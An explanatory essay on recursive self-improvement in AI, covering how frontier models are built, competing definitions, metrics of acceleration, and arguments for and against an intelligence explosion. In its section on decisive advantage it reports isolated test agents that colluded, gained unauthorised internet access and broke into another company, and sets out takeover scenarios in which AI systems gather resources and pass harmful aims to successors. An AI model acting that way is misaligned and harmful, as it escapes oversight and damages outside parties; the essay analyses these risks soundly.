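# Recursive self-improvement: how close AI is to building its own successors, and why that is hard to judge

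## What recursive self-improvement means and how a new AI model is built

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. Several AI companies now treat it as a goal. In a weak sense, it has been happening for years. Engineers use one generation of models to write code for the next, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* In a strong sense, AI would have to pick the research questions, design its successor (the next, more capable model) and train it with nobody in charge. There is no public evidence of that. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, found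 that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That finding is limited to disclosed systems, and companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them.

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before any system could attempt it. He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good wanted this to happen soon, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

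Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion need not follow if good ideas get harder to find, or if something else progress depends on runs short. Good's argument includes only intelligence, but a company that builds AI today also needs chips, data and months of training time at particular points in the work.

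### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) consists mostly of an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts automatically. People write the code, the tests and the plan for the training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding what experiments to run and interpreting the results.

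Some lists divide the work more finely. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, found the American government's standard catalogue of occupations useless for tracking automation in this field, because the first task it lists for a computer scientist is roughly "analyse problems to develop solutions". The replacement described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks. Those tasks fall into six phases, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

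It is easier to follow one idea through. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if the hard problems came late in its training and not at random. (The example is invented.)

The first step is deciding to pursue the hunch. People come up with the idea and judge that it deserves a share of the company's chips. This step doesn't use computing power, but its scarcity affects the choice because a company has far more ideas than it can test. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

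The next step is to write the code, in this case a program that sorts problems by difficulty and feeds them to the model in order. A person can write it, but more and more often an AI agent does. An agent is a model that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. In that case, the person describes what the program should do and checks it, and the computing power goes into running the agent. Anthropic found that when agents write code quickly enough, human review becomes the bottleneck.

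Then the researcher tests the idea on a small scale. The company trains two small models that differ only in the order of their problems and compares their scores. Researchers call the computing power used for such tests experiment compute, to distinguish it from the computing power used to train the final model. AI companies often devote a large part of their chips to these tests. People or agents still have to decide whether a two-point gap is an effect or noise. A worse difficulty is that a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat this as unsettled because small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, yet researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

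Meanwhile, other staff gather data by picking sources, writing rules for what to throw away and commissioning examples from experts. Filtering the data takes computing power, as does running the models that write synthetic training text. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, lists generating and filtering this data among the jobs that companies have largely passed to AI.

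Pretraining is a stage that consists almost entirely of automated computation. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly toward the right answer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. People choose the model's size and the mixture of data, then watch for crashes. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. New ideas during those months don't speed up the current run, although a better method could shorten the next one.

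In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts, often many for each task, takes computing power. People supply the tasks and decide what deserves a high score, though other models now assign much of the reward. The method works very well for mathematics problems with known answers but badly for research plans, because judging a plan may take months and the result may still be arguable.

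Evaluation means testing the abilities and safety of the finished or half-finished model. This also takes computing power. Models increasingly write the tests and summarise the results, while people decide which results would be good enough, or worrying enough, to change the plan.

Finally, somebody decides what to keep. If reordering the problems raised the small model's score but made no difference in the large one, for example, they would drop the idea. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior people still make the larger decisions, such as whether to pay for a big training run and whether to release the model.

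Besides the model, this process produces algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same capability from less computing power. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on the basic pretraining task fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Algorithmic progress is the output that AI researchers, human or artificial, can most directly increase.

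But an idea has to succeed at every step in this sequence to improve the next model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole development process, and in its model only part of any gain in research productivity becomes capability in a working successor. An agent could invent a hundred training tricks without help and still contribute nothing if they all fail when the company tries them at full size. So measuring how independently AI works does not show how much it improves the next model.

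### Four claims that come apart

People who argue about recursive self-improvement are often arguing about different claims. The first is that AI helps with AI research, the second is that AI does all of it, the third is that progress gets faster, and the fourth is that this speed-up causes further speed-ups. Each claim can be true without the next, as the example of an imaginary company shows.

A hypothetical AI company has forty researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Each year it builds one new model, which scores ten points higher than the last on some fixed scale. The company then gives its researchers coding agents, and code that took a week to write now takes an afternoon. AI is clearly helping, but people still choose each experiment and interpret the result.

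Now the company replaces all forty researchers with agents whose choices are exactly as good as theirs. This is full automation, because no human labour remains, even in choosing the questions. But there is still a queue to test ideas on the same chips, and the big training run still takes three months. The next model arrives a year later and is ten points better, which is the same rate of progress as before.

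Suppose instead that the agents choose experiments so well that the same chips yield twice as many useful findings. The next model is twenty points better, double the previous gain. By the following year the easy findings are gone, and the better agents only just make up for the loss, so the gain is twenty points again. If the same thing happens every year, the company keeps working at double its old pace without speeding up further.

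For the fourth claim to hold, the yearly gains would have to keep growing, for example from 20 to 28 to 40, with no new chips or hires. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that better AI is enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Whether it happens depends on how much each better model adds to research compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find.

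The claims also don't have to come true in order. Progress can speed up long before AI does all the work, if people with good tools get more done. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, objected that the company's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR later investigated inside Anthropic and found such acceleration. People remained in control, and much of the speed-up came from using models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Progress can also speed up without AI's help if a company buys more chips, so anyone who wants to credit AI first has to rule out extra chips as the cause.

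An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, and the term has more than one meaning. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a mathematical definition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects the second to happen literally; the infinity marks the point where the model stops describing the world. The first meaning is the one that matters for judging what companies might do.

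### Competing definitions

Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" differ. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI allows for a milder form that can occur "even while people remain involved", as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. Ord's definition is the broadest, ranging from cases where humans do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it, and including gains that quickly fizzle out.

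Under Ord's definition, the first chatbot that wrote a useful piece of training code was already part of recursive self-improvement, but under Anthropic's, nothing yet qualifies. Two executives describing the same laboratory could therefore truthfully say that the process is well under way and that it has not begun.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found researchers using "self-improvement" for a model that revises a draft answer, for training on text that a model generated itself, for agents that rewrite their own code and for systems that carry out research. Revising a draft answer does not change the model itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak and strong recursive self-improvement. In the weak kind, a system gets better within a fixed method and eventually reaches diminishing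 returns. In the strong kind, the ability to make improvements also improves. This distinction is useful, but it does not depend on how much humans are involved. A laboratory full of people could in principle meet the strong definition if its AI kept making the whole laboratory better at improving AI.

In recursive self-improvement, the successor may be an entirely new model trained from scratch, although the word "self" suggests one program editing its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the "self" is only structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop spread across agents, people, automated tests and computers, and says that anyone who claims autonomy should specify where and how much humans are involved.

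The broad sense of "recursive self-improvement" is more useful than the strict sense, which applies only at the very end of the process and doesn't distinguish the earlier stages. But calling something recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is almost uninformative without stating how much of the work humans do. That amount deserves more attention than the choice of definition.

### Uplift, acceleration and two yardsticks

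Uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. It is smaller than the growth in the researcher's code output when coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard economic formula in which uplift equals $M^{\beta}$, where $M$ is the factor by which code output has grown and $\beta$ is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If a researcher used to spend half the day on code and now produces four times as much of it, the uplift is $4^{0.5} = 2$.

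The company also does not then develop models twice as fast, because its researchers still share the same chips. Kwa cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speed of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. With no additional computing power, an uplift of 2 would make research about 1.46 times as fast ($2^{0.55}$). The exponent is a rough guess, but labour uplift and research speed are different quantities, and reports often confuse them. Faster work also may not produce proportionally more value. Someone may finish tasks three times as fast but spend part of the saved time on things that were barely worth doing. This is one reason why METR (2026), in a survey of people who use AI at work, expected answers about speed to overstate the change in value.

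Acceleration means that models are improving faster than they did in an earlier period. Detecting it requires a scale that covers both periods, and ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) don't last long enough. Models soon score close to full marks, researchers write a harder test, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says this leaves nothing on which to draw a long-term trend line.

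A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a medium one, while a new model scores 85% on the medium test and 20% on a hard one but hasn't taken the easy one. The medium test shows how far apart the models are, because both have taken it. The new model's two results show how much harder the hard test is than the medium one. Combining these comparisons gives each model a number, perhaps 100 for the old and 120 for the new. If those two models came out a year apart, and models from the next two years score 140 and 180, the pace of improvement doubled in the final year, from 20 points to 40.

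Epoch AI publishes the best-known index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI. The points have no natural unit, so saying that progress is "twice as fast" assumes that a point means about the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. An apparent acceleration could also be just a lucky year. To tell the difference, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several candidate trends, some straight and some bending upward, and compares how well they predict data left out of the fit.

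METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose a tester has ten tasks that take a person five minutes, ten that take half an hour, ten that take two hours and ten that take a full day. A model completes all of the five-minute tasks, eight of the half-hour ones, five of the two-hour ones and one of the full-day ones. Its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. (METR fits a smooth curve to its results, but the idea is the same.) The model might need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

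The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, its 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, according to figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A horizon that keeps doubling every seven months is growing at a constant proportional rate, which is easy to mistake for acceleration. Only a shorter doubling time would count as a speed-up.

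Both measures depend on tasks that someone can grade. Choosing which of a hundred experiments should get the chips is usually not such a task. For this reason, METR limited its conclusion about faster progress at Anthropic, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, to "well-specified tasks".

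## The case that AI could learn and multiply fast enough for a decisive shift

Some researchers think AI could speed up its own development so much that whoever controls it, or the AI itself, gains a lead nobody else can close. Their reasoning starts with the fact that a company can copy a trained model. The copies can share what they learn, work fast and around the clock, and produce better models.

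The fullest recent statement of this case is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark's companies are trying to automate AI research, so both men know the work at first hand but also have an interest in how people see it. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, also a co-author, had already argued much the same thing for several years, so his papers and this one are not independent support for each other.

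### A workforce that grows with the supply of chips

Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. A frontier model is also slow and expensive to train, but the company only has to train it once. It can then copy the weights onto as many chips as it has. In *How fast could robot production scale up?*, Denain and Rivière contrast this with robots, each of which has to be built in a factory from physical components.

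The size of an AI workforce therefore depends mainly on computing power, which companies can add faster than universities can train graduates. Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of this spending goes to serving customers, but a company could move some of it to research.

The chips that trained a model could also run many copies of it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the number in the millions, but anyone can reproduce this kind of estimate with three assumptions.

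The first assumption is that the training run takes $5 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations spread over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. (This is a round number for illustration, and no company has published it.) The chips then perform

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{19}$$

operations a second. Next, assume that the finished model needs $4 \times 10^{11}$ operations to produce a token, which is a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. That falls within the range that Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Finally, let each copy produce 10 tokens a second. This is slightly faster than human thought, which Epoch AI puts at about 380 words a minute. Each copy then uses $4 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second, and the number of copies is

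$$\frac{5.8 \times 10^{19}}{4 \times 10^{12}} \approx 14 \text{ million}.$$

This number is far higher than the number of useful researchers the company would get. Chips do fewer useful operations per second when they generate text than when they train a model, partly because they spend time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that chips generating text reach only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. The company also needs chips for experiments and for training the next model. A model often uses more tokens than a person would to do the same work. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which would be 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. A copy running around the clock at 10 tokens a second produces only 864,000 tokens a day.

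| Step | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Raw copies | All the training chips run copies at the training rate | 14 million copies |
| Slower text generation | Chips reach 10% of their theoretical speed, against 40% in training | 3.6 million copies |
| Other uses of the chips | Half of them go to experiments and training | 1.8 million copies |
| Tokens for a day's work | 0.8 to 8 million tokens each | About 200,000 to 2 million human workdays per day |

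Even the bottom of that range is about twenty times the combined staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000. But the calculation assumes that a model good enough to replace a researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models. If it needed a hundred times more, perhaps because it had to think for much longer about each problem, the same chips would supply the equivalent of only 2,000 to 20,000 people. Nobody knows yet how much computing power it would need, and this matters more than any other number in the table.

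Published estimates vary widely for similar reasons. Epoch AI estimated 7 million "digital workers" for OpenAI, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only tasks that models could already do. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, assuming that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as current ones. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an older Cold Takes essay by the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, estimated several hundred million copies running for a year, based on a hypothetical future training run 2,000 times larger than the one above.

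Davidson told Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. Millions of copies of a model as good as those researchers would be an enormous change. But the model would have to be that good to begin with, because copying it doesn't improve its ability, and a million average researchers might never have the idea that one exceptional researcher has.

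### Pooling what the copies learn

People pass on knowledge slowly, through lectures, papers and years of supervision. Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that identical digital networks can share it much faster, because thousands of copies can each train on different data and then average the changes to their weights.

Two copies of the same model can share what they learn by averaging their weights. Suppose one copy reads chemistry, and its training program calculates that a certain weight should rise from 0.50 to 0.52. The other reads law, and its program calculates that the same weight should rise to 0.56. Both copies set the weight to 0.54 and average every other weight in the same way. Each then has some of the benefit of everything the two have read. This works because a given weight plays the same role in both copies. Two human brains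 have no such matching connections, so one person cannot absorb another's education by averaging. In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview excerpt on CEOInterviews, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they do this.

Companies already use this method during training, when many machines process different parts of the data and combine their adjustments. Hinton says this is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. But agents working in a laboratory do not normally learn this way, because companies leave a model's weights fixed once it is in use. If an agent spends a week finding out why a training run keeps crashing, it can write down the answer for other agents to read, but it does not become a better engineer through the experience, as a human newcomer would, and the next copy starts from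 the same weights.

According to Epoch AI, AI systems could accumulate knowledge much faster than people if millions of copies learned from their work and shared the results. Current agents do only some of this, which is a serious gap in the case.

AI agents can still make a lot of progress by exchanging notes. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. After 800 hours of combined agent time, they had closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

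A company can also collect records of its agents' successful work and train the next version on them. The copies would then learn in batches, perhaps every few months, which is slower than the continuous pooling Hinton describes, but each round still updates every copy at once. Deciding which lessons to keep is harder, because research plans take as long to judge here as they do in reinforcement learning.

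### Copies that make the same mistakes

Averaging works because the copies are identical, but identical copies also have the same blind spots. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw in an experiment. A hundred reviewers who judge independently will almost certainly find it, since the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, but a hundred who think exactly alike still have only a 10% chance. Real copies fall in between, because a model's output is partly random and a company can give each copy different instructions.

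*Athanor* (2026) gives an example from AI research. Four agents spent several days improving a pretrained model, with 447 datasets to choose from. Within an hour, all four had picked the same collection of reasoning examples as their main source. None ran a controlled comparison with an alternative. The collection made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture, and the four agents together looked at only 43 datasets. One agent noticed the problem after 36 hours, but the alternatives it tried scored lower, and by the fourth day all four were refining the same model. The shared choice may have been a good one, but the team had lost most of the benefit of having four researchers and had little way to tell whether a better option was available.

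Agents that work together may also grow more alike over time. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that groups of agents overlooked similar security flaws in code. When agents reviewed scientific papers, they increasingly favoured some research areas over others. A company that let such a group set its research priorities might devote nearly all its computing power to one approach without anyone deciding to.

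Mixing different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different companies' models also tend to make similar mistakes. The overlap was greater among models from the same company and among larger models, and more accurate models made similar mistakes too. This weakens the case because a company would choose larger and more accurate models as researchers.

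The objection applies least to work that an experiment can check. If a thousand copies all write the same faulty program, the program crashes, and one correction can go to all of them. The objection applies much more to choosing what to work on. For that, a million copies may be worth only a few independent minds, and the workforce figures above are too high.

### Working faster

A person works about 40 hours a week, while a copy of an AI can work all 168, about four times as many. Copies could also work faster than people, and Amodei expects them to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes AI companies whose effective workforces grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of whom will "neither sleep nor eat".

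A fixed supply of chips can run more copies of an AI only if each runs more slowly. If each copy in the earlier calculation ran 30 times faster, there would be about 480,000 of them instead of 14 million. A company might still prefer fewer, faster copies, because some tasks cannot be divided among researchers. When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, ten people may finish the series no sooner than one.

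But thinking faster shortens only the thinking part of research. If a human researcher runs ten experiments in a row, each taking a day to plan and a day to run, the work takes 20 days. An AI researcher that thinks 30 times faster needs a little over 10, because running the experiments still takes 10. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world, or other software, may hold a fast model back.

### Better models and a larger workforce

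All the steps so far could happen once and then stop, which would speed up progress without making the acceleration self-sustaining. In Chan and colleagues' account, further acceleration comes from a loop in which AI systems expand the research workforce, that workforce builds better systems, and those systems expand the workforce again.

Making models cheaper to run is enough to start this loop. Ord writes the amount of AI labour as

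$$L = C \times A,$$

where $C$ is the computing power devoted to the research and $A$ is how efficiently the AI uses it. If 100,000 copies find a way to halve the cost of running themselves, the same chips can run 200,000. Ord calls the extreme case a "labour explosion", because the copies become more numerous without becoming any cleverer. He treats it as a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making better models.

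Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many copies of an AI system in about 21 months. Chan and colleagues point out that the American scientific research workforce took seven decades to grow by the same factor. But some of the fall in cost comes from better chips, so software improvements alone would take longer. People have also done much of the work so far, so the trend doesn't show that AI could sustain it alone.

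Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can install a better model across its laboratory almost immediately, while a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction. Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves, as when faster chips ran better programs for designing chips. But Chan and colleagues argue that AI is different because it could take over a growing share of the whole process, so that each improvement speeds up more of the work that leads to the next.

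One argument that more research labour could plausibly bring large gains is based on the reverse case. If AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would surely slow dramatically. This suggests that research labour matters, but it doesn't show that having ten times as much would help as much as losing nine-tenths of it would hurt. A lab with too few researchers leaves chips idle, but once all the chips are in use, additional researchers have to wait for them.

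Chan and colleagues accept that diminishing returns and shortages of computing power could stop recursive self-improvement. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but say that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set one off.

Davidson starts from the point at which AI can already do all the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Daniel Eth argue that a company could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This would speed up progress immediately, and the feedback loop could speed it up further. They think much more advanced systems could follow within months, even without more chips.

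In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times faster, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Their middle estimate is that software would at first improve only eight times faster, partly because the AI systems would still have to share the same chips for experiments. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of ordinary AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

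They describe these figures as a back-of-the-envelope calculation that relies on guesswork. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand new results, check their safety or assess legal risks. Such checks would slow a company down, so the estimate describes what might be technically possible if people chose not to intervene.

Some of the most startling versions of the claim are less extreme than they sound. Transformer reports Davidson's suggestion of a thousandfold leap in capabilities in a single year. Davidson and Houlden measure progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with algorithmic progress and has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes three years, the same time that separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. That would be a lot to absorb in one year, but it is far from infinite progress.

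### What would make the shift decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. The holder might be a company, a state or an AI system. The first to build a better model would have this advantage only if all the others together could not resist or catch up.

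Faster progress makes such a lead more likely because it turns a small gap in time into a large gap in ability. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its rival, then speeds up tenfold while the rival does not. Over the next six months, the leader makes five years of progress at the ordinary pace and the rival makes half a year, so the lead grows from half a year of progress to five years. Ord expects this effect to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But the gap could shrink again if the rival automates its own research soon afterwards, copies the leader's methods or steals its model.

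A large lead in AI also has to become power over other people. Bostrom imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers", which, according to Cold Takes, include hacking into software around the world, manipulating people and designing weapons that no army could withstand. Karnofsky thinks AI would not need to be that clever, because hundreds of millions of systems with ordinary human abilities could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies until they had more resources than humanity did. He assumes that the systems would work together against people, and leaves why they would do so to other essays.

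A recent incident makes at least the cooperation less hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, to work on a test of their hacking skills. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to cooperate, though this was a long way from trying to take over the world. Copies' similarity makes them worse at independent research, but it could also make it easier for them to act together.

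It could also concentrate power among people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if up to five companies each ran a million copies of a few models, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. A flaw in one model's values would then be present in all its copies. Ord adds that a single AI with harmful aims could deliberately pass them on to every later system it helped build.

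Chan and colleagues suggest, more narrowly, that a country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberattacks, and that rivals who feared this might strike first. They also give reasons why the lead might not become decisive. Even a superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much, because experiments take time and new materials need supply chains. The technology could spread to rivals, and some advances might help defenders more than attackers. The step from rapid AI research to overwhelming power has the least evidence of any step in the case.

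A shift could still be decisive in a weaker sense if its effects became irreversible before governments and other institutions could respond. Chan and colleagues use viruses and vaccines as an example. AI might speed up the design of both equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. In computer security, by contrast, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of software. Anthropic points out that no amount of intelligence can show today what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution. These delays would limit how quickly a laboratory could change the rest of the world, but they would equally slow the people trying to control the laboratory.

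## The case that automated machine learning is not yet AI building AI

Sceptics argue that the systems people now call self-improving are examples of automated machine learning, an older technique in which software searches for better model designs, code or training settings, using a goal and a score that people have set. This is narrower than doing all of a researcher's work, which the case for a decisive shift assumes AI will be able to do. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AI "magically" producing better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He pointed out that programs that refine their own performance in response to feedback have existed for decades.

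The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, supports much of this case. It separates bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the test or the method it uses to improve. Nearly all the papers describe the bounded kind, usually with a program scoring each change and people auditing the results. But the survey covers only published work.

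Real systems can be ranked by how much of the work people have handed over to them. At the lowest level, software tunes a design that people supply. Further up, it rewrites code to raise a score, and further still, it turns a raw model into a working assistant. At the highest level, it would choose the research questions and build a better successor. Researchers in China posted a similar five-level scale in September 2026, in a paper that has not been peer reviewed. According to Live Science, people lead development at the lower levels of that scale, while AI systems at the higher levels find their own weaknesses, decide how to fix them, and eventually improve the way they improve themselves.

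### Tuning a design that people supply

Engineers used to choose a neural network's layers and connections by hand. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a way to automate this, called neural architecture search. One network proposed a design, and a program trained it and scored it on images it had not seen. The first network then learned from the score to propose better designs. The best results roughly matched good hand-made networks. But Zoph and Le still chose the task, how designs were scored and the parts that a design could contain. The search produced image classifiers, which cannot design networks, so a better classifier could not help with the next search.

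AutoML-Zero, another Google project, gave the software far more freedom in 2020. It started from empty programs and a list of basic mathematical operations, made random changes, and kept the programs that learned best on small image tasks. It rediscovered simple neural networks and the standard method of training them, which was impressive given how little it started with, but researchers had known about both for decades. People still chose the tasks and how to score the programs, and the programs it found did not run the next search.

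### Rewriting code to raise a score

Random changes to a program usually break it, but language models can propose changes that are likely to work, which makes the same kind of search much more powerful. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, people supply a starting program and a second program that scores each new version. A language model suggests edits, the scoring program tests them, and AlphaEvolve includes some of the best versions in its prompts for further edits.

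AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices (the main calculation in neural networks), better schedules for Google's data centres and simpler circuits for its AI chips. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls it the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development. Google DeepMind reported that one of the faster programs cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it helped to train its own successors, but a 1% saving shortens a 90-day training run by less than a day.

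The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune, is a coding agent that changes its own code, so it comes closer to the popular picture of a program editing itself. According to todayheadline's *AI that can modify and improve its own code is here*, the agent takes a test of coding ability, reads the logs of its attempts, then proposes and makes one change to itself. The new version takes the test and, as long as its code runs, goes into an archive even if it scored lower than its parent. The next change can start from any version in the archive, because a version that looks worse now may lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the agent's score on the benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. On another coding test, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

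In this case each improvement can help with the next, because an agent that codes better should also be better at rewriting itself. But the agent changed only its harness (the code, instructions and tools around a language model), while the model's weights stayed the same. Sakana's researchers also chose the tests and wrote the rules for which versions to keep, and the agent could change neither.

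Work on the harness alone can still achieve a lot. *RSIAgent* (2026) describes a system that explores an unfamiliar computer environment and stores what it learns for later use. The system used two open models without changing their weights. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, the share of tasks it fully completed rose from 37.8% to 42.7%. Its score with partial credit rose from about 72 to 79, more than six points above that of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. So work called "recursive self-improvement" can raise benchmark scores substantially without anyone, human or AI, building a better model.

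Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied the same approach to training in his 2026 autoresearch project. An agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. Karpathy reported that about two days of this cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by about 11%. He chose the goal and the measure. The agent was a separate and much larger model, so the improvements did not make the agent itself more capable.

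### A 52-fold speed-up and what it measures

AI companies test their own models on much the same kind of work. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

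The 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test depends on how slow the starting code was. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains frontier models, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve's 1% is probably a better guide to how much one such improvement helps at full scale. Anthropic's test does show how quickly models have improved at the task, since the task stayed the same while the speedup rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year.

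OpenAI has a comparable test called NanoGPT, in which a model tries to cut the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set accuracy. This probably leaves more room for invention than Anthropic's test, because the model can use a method that learns from fewer examples as well as write faster code. Thezvi's blog review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the score of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "a huge jump" and an example of how fast AI goes from slightly helpful to very helpful at a task. It also says that OpenAI's tests of this kind don't give a good picture unless they are combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

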